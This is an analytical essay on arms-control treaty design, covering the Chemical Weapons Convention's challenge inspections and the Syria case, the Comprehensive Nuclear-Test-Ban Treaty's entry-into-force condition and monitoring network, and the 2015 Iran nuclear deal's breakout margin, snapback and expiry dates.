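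After the inspectors land, the host has up to 36 hours to bring them to the site's perimeter and up to 108 hours from their arrival in the country to let them inside. They can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but as many as five days may pass between the notice and the moment they first enter a building.

In almost thirty years, no party has requested a challenge inspection. Supporters of the clause say it works as a deterrent. A government that joined in 1997 and thought of hiding a stockpile knew that a rival whose intelligence services found out could request an inspection. This may have encouraged honest declarations in the early years, although nobody has produced documents showing that it did.

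Deterrence cannot explain why no party asked for a challenge inspection in Syria. *Nowhere to Hide*, a count cited in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), found at least 336 chemical attacks there and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. Year after year, the United States has also accused several other parties of hiding programmes, but it has not asked for a challenge inspection of any of them.

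A more convincing explanation is that governments think a request is too risky. Suppose an accuser is 70 per cent sure that a site holds weapons, and the delay gives the host an even chance of removing them. The inspectors have only a 35 per cent chance of finding anything. If they find nothing, the accuser should still put the chance that the host was cheating at about 54 per cent, but many governments would conclude that the inspectors had cleared the host. The accuser might also have revealed its intelligence sources, and it could expect a request to inspect its own military bases in return. The United States has added to the doubts with a law that lets its president refuse an inspection on security grounds.

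Governments also have less confrontational options. They can ask another party for an explanation, or invite OPCW experts to their own territory. In Syria, a special Executive Council decision of September 2013 already let inspectors visit sites that other parties named. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the OPCW can send a team in less than 24 hours to investigate an alleged attack. But the team also needs safe access, and after the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, investigators took two weeks to reach the site.

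These alternatives partly explain the disuse, but a threat deters only if its target believes somebody might carry it out. Each year without a request makes the first one look like a more serious accusation, so states become less likely to make it.

### Trade with states outside the convention

The convention restricts trade with non-parties, as the ozone treaty did a few years earlier. Parties may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. A party that exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-party needs a certificate from the buyer's government promising peaceful use.

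The best evidence that these limits influenced a government comes from the United States. In early 1997 many senators opposed ratification. The main American chemical trade association warned that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before it took effect. The association was lobbying, so it had reason to choose a high figure. Senators were also weighing military arguments, so the trade limits were probably one influence among several.

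The convention has grown from 87 parties at the start to 193, but the trade limits explain little of the later growth. Many of the later members had hardly any chemical industry, and Syria joined under the threat of American air strikes. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only states still outside. Israel has a large chemical industry and has stayed out despite a quarter of a century under the Schedule 2 ban. The limits cover a small part of the chemical trade, so they are too mild to persuade a government that has a security reason for staying out.

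### The declared stockpiles

Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of agent, and OPCW inspectors verified their destruction. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012.

The convention is only partly responsible for this. A 1985 American law already required the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on deep cuts. India's case is better evidence of the treaty's effect. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that they had no chemical weapons. In 1997, as a party to the convention, India declared about 1,000 tonnes of agent, and by 2009 it had destroyed all of it. South Korea reportedly destroyed a stockpile too, though it has never publicly confirmed that it had one. It did so even though North Korea stayed outside the convention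 and probably kept its own stockpile.

By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared chemical weapons that its forces abandoned in China during the Second World War.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. An international mission removed them during a civil war, and other countries destroyed most of them.

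Syria's declaration was false. From 2014 the OPCW's experts compared it with samples, documents and interviews and identified 26 issues that Syria had to explain. By March 2026 they had resolved only seven. President Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The inspectors could tell that the declaration conflicted with the evidence, but this did not lead them to the missing weapons. Meanwhile Syrian forces used chlorine repeatedly, and in April 2017 they used sarin again.

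The Security Council had resolved in 2013 to impose penalties if Syria broke the agreement. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That November it vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW inquiry that had blamed Syrian forces for several attacks.

No state has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, the OPCW's fact-finders could establish only whether such weapons had been used. The new Investigation and Identification Team could not enter Syria until February 2025, so it did most of its early work from outside. It has reported on seven attacks, blaming government forces for six and the so-called Islamic State for one. Its latest report, in January 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita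 in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days after the team's first report to declare everything connected with the attacks the team had investigated, disclose its remaining chemical weapons, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the parties suspended its right to vote and some other privileges, a penalty they had never imposed before. Syria's government still did not comply. The OPCW can do little more by itself, because economic or military measures require action by other governments or the Security Council.

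After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit suspected sites, and in January 2026 it handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. But even a cooperative government can lose evidence. When inspectors reached a military base near Aleppo that month to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials said the cylinders had already been removed and had reportedly gone to a local scrapyard for destruction.

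In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria reported another facility, a nerve-agent precursor, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026). In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*. The 2021 decision had required the director-general to report first that Syria had met the demands, and in November 2025 he had said that it had not yet done so. The council therefore rewarded cooperation before the work was complete. This was reasonable treatment of a government that had inherited the violation, but a future violator may now hope to regain its rights before disclosing everything.

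In August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014. All were empty. In late November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties that a team had just found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages by then, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

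Russia still disputes the findings against Assad. In September, its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging out the inquiry, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The National also reports that Syria is preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons. The attribution reports may help the prosecutors, although they did not stop Assad.

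### The poisonings attributed to Russia

The power to identify users of chemical weapons applies only to Syria. The Salisbury attack injured a former Russian spy and his daughter, and later led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. After the attack, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples. They confirmed which chemical it was but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

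In 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent. The following year, 45 parties put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, which gives a government ten days to reply. Russia met the deadline but responded largely with questions of its own, which shows that a deadline can't guarantee a useful answer.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments said that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon under the convention, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The general rule therefore covered the case without any change to the schedules. Russia's veto in the Security Council made enforcement much harder. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive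 Council in a 2023 election, and Britain used its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* in November 2025 to oppose Russia's attempt to return.

The war in Ukraine has exposed another gap, in the rules on tear gas. The convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Parties must declare which kinds they hold for law enforcement, but they need not accept regular inspections of their stocks. On three occasions, OPCW laboratories found a tear gas called CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using it, and the OPCW had no mandate to identify who did.

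In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blamed Russia. The British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, said that OPCW staff had confirmed the quality of Ukraine's methods, and asked the parties to let the OPCW identify those responsible. The director-general had told the Executive Council in March that the parties would have to decide this case by case, and that his staff could not open an inquiry into alleged attacks in Sudan on their own. If the OPCW had a permanent power to investigate attacks and name those responsible, the parties would not need a new vote after each one, but governments that expect to be accused have a strong reason to oppose this.

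## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: a demanding condition for entry into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). It has still not taken effect because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first, and nine of them have not. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, took effect about four years after it opened for signature.

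The treaty was meant to complete the ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in 1963, when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because, as Mayhew and colleagues note, Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. Testing continued underground for three more decades. A government can build a simple bomb without testing it, but it will have much less confidence in an untested design that is small or very powerful. A complete ban would therefore hold back both new and established nuclear powers.

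### The list of 44

The treaty takes effect 180 days after every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The annex lists the states that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the IAEA, and took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty.

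The reactor criterion was a way to cover eight states without singling them out: the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and India, Israel and Pakistan. Naming only those eight might have seemed to give the last three official nuclear status. But the list gave 36 other states the same veto over the treaty's entry into force. One was Bangladesh, which had no nuclear ambitions and said its decision would depend on "budgetary arithmetic", according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

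Rebecca Johnson, who followed the talks for British campaign groups, describes in *Unfinished Business* (2009) how several governments wanted the strict condition for different reasons. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Pakistan also wanted India bound, and Egypt wanted Israel bound. Russia apparently feared that China would stay out if India did. Britain saw the treaty mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and its ambassador, Michael Weston, objected that a condition based on a simple count of states gave "no guarantee of adherence" by the countries that mattered. British officials also expected the clause to reassure Pakistan, whose signature would then leave India isolated.

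India had warned for months that it would not join unless the nuclear powers accepted a timetable for disarmament. An earlier draft had listed the 37 states that would host the main monitoring stations, and India withdrew its stations from the planned network in response. The chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, then switched to the list based on reactors, which was harder for a state to leave. India blocked the treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. Pakistan voted in favour but declined to sign until its regional situation changed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed.

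Some negotiators had tried to prevent a single state's refusal from blocking the treaty's entry into force. The United States suggested a conference at which states that had ratified could waive the condition after two years. Ramaker proposed that if the required states had not all ratified within five years, 75 ratifications could be enough. Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan rejected his plan. The final text provides only for conferences on how to speed up ratification, which several delegates dismissed as "handwringing". After 25 years of such meetings, the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) describes the prospect of entry into force as unclear.

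Governments can't use the treaty's amendment procedure to change the entry-into-force clause, because Article VII allows amendments only after the treaty is in force. Governments that wanted a lower threshold would have to negotiate a separate agreement.

### The nine missing states

The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine.

| Position in 2026 | States |
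|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified, then withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Russia |

The United States was the first to sign the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Approval needed a two-thirds majority, and the vote was 48 in favor and 51 against. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban and that American weapons would stay reliable without tests.

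Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and later withdrew its ratification. According to the Arms Control Association, it said it did so to "mirror" the American position, and it remains a signatory with a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Withdrawing had little consequence for Russia because eight other states were already preventing the treaty from entering into force. When a treaty needs every state on a list to ratify, no holdout is solely to blame while others remain. Pakistan can point to India, for example, and Egypt to Israel.

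### Three ways to set the threshold

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened for signature | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11, representing two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |

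When a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications to enter into force, willing states can start without the others, which can put pressure on those that hesitate. Johnson writes that the Clinton administration warned senators in 1997 that the Chemical Weapons Convention would start without the United States, which would then miss out on important posts and early decisions. A state that holds out against the test-ban treaty faces no such deadline.

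The drawback is that the treaty may bind only the states that are willing to join. The NPT needed ratification by three nuclear powers and 40 other states, and it took effect in 1970. France and China joined in 1992, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have. If the NPT had required all five to ratify, it would still not be in force.

When a treaty cannot enter into force until every state on a list has ratified it, no listed state can be bound before a listed rival. Pakistan could have ratified the test-ban treaty knowing that it would not be bound before India. But requiring every listed state to ratify also makes entry into force less likely. If each of the 44 listed states had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify is about 41 per cent (0.98^44). At 95 per cent each, it falls to about 10 per cent. In practice, states' decisions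 affect one another, so an American ratification might bring others with it, just as India's refusal has helped to keep Pakistan out.

The Montreal Protocol's weighted rule, like Kyoto's, avoids both extremes, because only a state or group with more than a third of world consumption of the controlled chemicals could block entry into force. Weighting by consumption suits ozone damage, which grows with the total quantity of chemicals released. A weighted rule is harder to apply to nuclear tests, because one test by a small state can lead its neighbour to respond. Weighting by past tests would also have let the United States block the treaty alone, because it had conducted about half of them.

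We can apply some of the rules that negotiators discussed to the ratifications in place in 2026.

| Rule | Ratifications in 2026 | Would the treaty be in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 60 states (Australia) | 179 | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states (Sweden) | 179, but only Britain and France among the five | No |
| 95 per cent of a list (United States), here 42 of the 44 | 35 of the 44 | No |

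Even two of the more flexible proposals would have failed, because they still depended on states that have not ratified. The proposal for a simple count of 60 ratifications would have succeeded, but states might have behaved differently under it. Britain and France ratified in 1998 knowing that the treaty would not bind them until it also bound the United States, Russia and China. They might have waited under a simple count.

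A withdrawal clause also protects states that join. The test-ban treaty's clause resembles the ABM Treaty's and requires six months' notice. Pakistan argued during the talks that another country's test could justify leaving. On that reading, a state that joined under a low threshold for entry into force could leave if its rival tested, but it would have to wait six months before testing in response.

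### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The states that signed the treaty began building its monitoring system without waiting for it to take effect. They set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, according to CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*. Its staff in Vienna collect data from stations around the world and share them with the signatories, which pay for the work.

The plan for the treaty's monitoring network called for 337 facilities. These were 170 seismic stations to record waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations to detect sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations to detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 80 stations to sample the air for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories to analyse the samples. Forty of the air-sampling stations would also test for radioactive gases such as xenon, which can seep out of the ground after an underground explosion.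 About nine in ten of the facilities are now in operation. India's places on the list of facilities are still unfilled.

Analysts can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake using seismic data, because an explosion pushes outward in all directions while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. But they need radioactive traces to tell a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one, which seismic data cannot show.

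North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, which is small for a nuclear weapon. According to a comment in Johnson's book by Tibor Tóth, then head of the Vienna organisation, 20 stations detected the test even though the network was only 60 per cent complete. A station in Canada picked up xenon from it about two weeks later. In 2009 the seismic stations located a larger test, but the network found no radioactive gas. A station in Japan detected gas from the 2013 test, but only after about 55 days. The network also detected both tests in 2016 and the much larger one in 2017.

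This is a good record, but North Korea announced its tests and wanted others to believe they had happened. A government that wanted to hide a test would choose a very small explosion and might set it off in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves.

### What the treaty would add

If the treaty were in force, a party that suspected a test could request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it. The inspection would therefore not go ahead if 22 members voted against it or abstained. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that convention's own council votes to stop it.

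If the council approved, inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. They could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for aftershocks and radioactive gas, and might eventually drill for samples. They would need to move quickly because aftershocks fade and some of the gases decay within weeks. Managed access would apply, much as it does under the chemical convention. The council could penalise a government for a frivolous request, for example by making it pay for the preparations.

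The 2009 test shows why inspectors could be useful. The seismic evidence strongly suggested a nuclear explosion, but a team near the site might have found the gas that distant stations missed. Without the treaty in force, inspectors can visit only if the host invites them.

The duty to give six months' notice of withdrawal and explain it to the UN Security Council is also not yet in force, so a signatory that decided to test today would not owe other states that warning. The conference of the parties, which could suspend a violator's rights or recommend collective measures against it, does not yet exist.

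*Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) suggests, as a fallback, that states that have ratified could apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. This would give them a firmer legal basis for the monitoring network, but would not oblige Russia or China to admit inspectors. American negotiators raised a similar objection in the 1990s, arguing that a provisional arrangement could not compel a suspected violator to accept inspection.

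### Why testing nearly stopped

Governments have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before negotiations on the treaty began in 1994. These dates do not support Johnson's broad claim that without the treaty all the nuclear-armed states would still be testing. In 1992 the US Congress required a nine-month pause in testing and told the government to seek a complete ban by September 1996, so the moratorium helped to produce the treaty.

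France and China are better evidence of the treaty's effect. France broke its own moratorium to conduct six tests in 1995 and 1996, and China tested during the negotiations. Both stopped in 1996, shortly before they signed. China's ambassador had said his country would stop testing once the treaty entered into force, but it stopped without waiting for that.

Computer simulation is another possible explanation for restraint. India complained during the talks that France and China were using their final tests to gather simulation data. After more than a thousand tests, the United States could maintain its weapons with supercomputers and with experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It also had a selfish reason for restraint, because China had conducted only about 45 tests and would probably learn more from a general return to testing. Simulation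 is a weaker explanation for India and Pakistan, which have not tested since 1998 despite having data from very few tests.

Political pressure may better explain why India and Pakistan have not tested again. Both faced sanctions after their 1998 tests, and France had met protests around the world in 1995. Earlier test bans contributed to this pressure. France never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it ended its atmospheric tests in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China, which also never joined, conducted its last atmospheric test in 1980.

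Political damage is therefore only partly a rival explanation, because a treaty can make a test more embarrassing even for a state that has not joined. The 1996 treaty probably helped determine when France and China stopped testing, and it has given other governments a standard for condemning later tests. It deserves less credit for the American, British and Russian halts, which came earlier.

### Threats and accusations in 2025 and 2026

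In late October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", and he accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Within days of Trump's announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Such tests would be compatible with the treaty, which does not ban testing missiles or a weapon's non-nuclear parts.

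The dispute with Russia and China is partly about very small explosions. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1999 that the treaty forbade any experiment producing "any [nuclear] yield whatsoever". Johnson reports that a former Chinese delegate described the same understanding in 2009, though he could not confirm that a formal record existed. Since 2019 the State Department has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities.

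In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno of the State Department made a more specific charge, telling the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used methods that muffle seismic waves. China rejected the accusation. Robert Floyd, the head of the Vienna organisation, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. The lack of a detection does not settle the matter, because the network could miss a small enough explosion.

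Floyd has warned that if any country tests, others will follow. He wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify the treaty together, which would spare each of them from going first. Six other states would still have to ratify before anyone could demand an inspection.

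## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal: a time margin, automatic sanctions and expiry dates

Iran belongs to the NPT, which forbids it to build a nuclear bomb but lets it enrich uranium under IAEA safeguards. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant. From 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions to make Iran stop enriching, but Iran continued. In July 2015 it accepted limits far tighter than the NPT's in return for sanctions relief. The other participants in the deal were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

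Their agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), was not a treaty. It listed "voluntary measures", and no legislature ratified it. President Obama had no prospect of winning the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty would have required. The United States later called the deal a "non-binding political" arrangement in a legal argument that the United Nations (2020) circulated.

Six days after the deal, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed Iran's nuclear limits without making them legally binding. Its rules for ending and restoring UN sanctions, however, bound every UN member. The governments wrote into both the deal and the resolution that the deal set no precedent. The deal's clauses are still worth studying because the negotiators derived the nuclear limits from a time margin and designed the sanctions so that a veto could not block their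 return.

### A year's warning

Obama told his negotiators that, for ten years, a deal must keep Iran at least a year away from producing enough material for one weapon, according to the White House's *Background Conference Call on Iran* (2015). Officials called the time Iran would need to produce that much material the "breakout time". Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz estimated that before the deal it was two to three months, according to JTA's *Moniz Iran deal affords one year buffer to prevent nuclear breakout* (2015).

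Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a country has, how highly enriched it is, and how many centrifuges the country can use. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. It had about 10,000 kilograms of enriched uranium before the deal. For ten years, it could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of them its oldest model, the IR-1.

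A rough calculation shows why the negotiators needed all three limits. It assumes that one weapon requires 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and that the 5,060 centrifuges do 4,400 units of enrichment work a year. The standard formula gives the following times, ignoring the time needed to rearrange the machines.

| Iran's position | Work needed | Work done per year | Time |
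|---|---|---|---|
| All three limits in place | 4,400 | 4,400 | 12 months |
| Unlimited stock at 3.67 per cent | 1,460 | 4,400 | 4 months |
| Four times as many centrifuges | 4,400 | 17,600 | 3 months |
| Ample stock at 60 per cent | 60 | 4,400 | 5 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start, when it is still mostly uranium-238. The 300 kilograms of enriched uranium that Iran was allowed to keep could supply only about a quarter of the material for a weapon, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. If Iran had evaded any one of the three limits, the other two could not have preserved the one-year margin.

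The margin is meant to give other states time to respond, so the limits need not make a weapon impossible. If inspectors take one month to notice a breakout and governments argue for three more, a one-year margin leaves eight months for diplomacy, sanctions or force. If the margin were only three months, Iran would have the material before governments had decided what to do.

Moniz said in 2016 that the world would have "more than enough time to respond", according to The Iran Primer. A senator had already objected in *Senate Hearing 113-677* that after a year's warning "our only option at that point will likely be a military option". Sanctions had taken years to build, and he doubted that governments could rebuild them quickly.

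The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. American officials thought Iran was more likely to use a secret one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A secret plant would need both uranium and centrifuges, so the deal let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its main centrifuge parts for 20. Iran also agreed to redesign its Arak reactor to produce much less plutonium, and to send the spent fuel abroad.

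### How the sanctions could return

In 1946 Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over penalties. Resolution 2231 kept the veto but changed the question the Council voted on. The procedure had four steps.

1. A participant complained to a joint commission of all the participants. The commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board had up to 35 days to settle the matter, unless the participants agreed to extend the talks.
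2. If the complaint remained unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
4. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

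A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia could have vetoed new sanctions, but under snapback it could stop the old ones from returning only if the Council passed a resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Any one of the seven states in the deal could start the process (Galbraith, 2021). Snapback took about 65 days, well within the one-year margin but about as long as Iran's breakout time before the deal.

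The snapback procedure could not impose a lighter penalty for a minor breach, because it restored all the old UN sanctions together. Iran had also stated that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A government that used snapback over a few extra kilograms of uranium would therefore have risked losing every other limit on Iran's nuclear program.

Snapback was also of no use to Iran. If the United States broke its commitments, Iran could complain to the joint commission and then stop meeting its own commitments.

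### Iran could wait

The deal's nuclear limits ran from 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The term of the Security Council's resolution ran from the deal's formal adoption three months earlier.

| Provision | Planned end |
|---|---|
| Resolution 2231, including snapback | October 2025 |
| Cap of 5,060 centrifuges | January 2026 |
| Limits of 3.67 per cent and 300 kilograms | January 2031 |
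| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |
| NPT ban on nuclear weapons | None |

Critics argued that Iran could comply with the deal until its limits expired and then build a large enrichment industry without breaking any rule. *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, says the agreement permitted "massive growth". The deal's text described a gradual move by Iran to a commercial programme. The one-year margin would have begun to shrink in January 2026.

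Defenders of the deal mainly argued that the alternative was worse. Colin Kahl, a White House adviser, warned in 2015 that Iran could cut its breakout time to a month if the agreement collapsed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No better deal to find White House advisor claims*. Officials added that a president 15 years later would still have every option Obama had, plus 15 years of inspection records. Iran wanted to be treated eventually like other NPT parties, and the deal promised this. Permanent limits would have contradicted that promise, so Iran would probably have refused them, though nobody can show that it would have refused limits lasting a few years longer.

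The order of the expiry dates is harder to defend. Snapback was due to expire more than five years before the limits on Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment level. If Iran had broken those limits in 2027, the UN Security Council would have needed a new sanctions resolution, and Russia or China could have vetoed it.

### From compliance to war

Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges. Until the spring of 2018, the IAEA found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, except that in 2016 it twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

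President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected to the expiry dates, among other things, although the main enrichment limits still had more than seven years to run. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages from July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring, and that April it began enriching to 60 per cent. By May 2025, American military intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service.

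Returning to the deal would no longer have restored the full one-year margin, because Iran had learned to run more efficient centrifuges that it could use in a breakout. State Department officials reached this conclusion about the margin, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) warned that the knowledge Iran had gained "cannot be erased". A treaty that relies on a time margin therefore has to limit research as well as stocks, and a breach of the research limits is the hardest to reverse.

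In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

On 28 August Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day countdown. They offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but the agreement did not satisfy the Europeans.

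On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, and nine members voted against it (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). It fell five votes short of passing, so no veto was needed to defeat it. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

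In late February 2026, during further negotiations, the United States and Israel began a larger war, according to CFR's *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*. The heaviest fighting ended in April. In a June memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and IAEA director general Rafael Grossi expected inspectors to visit Iran's enrichment plants, according to India TV News' *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon* (2026). New clashes soon undermined the memorandum. By September the IAEA's board had voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in twenty years.

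The inspections did not happen. In November Grossi reported that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous three months. They could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). France's UN ambassador has said that amount is enough for about ten weapons. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would get no access until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Trump suggested that he no longer needed a deal.

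Before the June 2025 strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to build a complete weapon. Afterwards they estimated a year, and the 2026 war did not change that, according to *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026). The bombing therefore added about three months, while the loss of inspections made it much less certain that anyone would notice when Iran started. FDD nonetheless argues that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did, and American and Iranian officials agree that Iran has not resumed enrichment. *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026) reports that the physicist James Acton put the chance of an Iranian weapon within three years at 50 per cent.

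### Whether the sanctions took effect

Russia and China say the snapback was invalid. They argue that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal, that the United States had left it, and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Security Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue.

The text supports the Europeans' position. A participant only had to notify the Council of what it "believes" is significant non-performance, and the resolution's expiry did not cancel sanctions that had already returned. Russia and China have a better argument about the steps before notification, because under the deal a complaining state was expected to exhaust the dispute procedure in good faith. The Europeans began that procedure in January 2020, but the two sides disagree about whether the Europeans completed it.

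The United States had made a weaker claim in 2020. Two years after leaving the deal, it tried to trigger snapback, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most Council members rejected this, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by specifying whether a state that leaves the deal keeps the right to use snapback.

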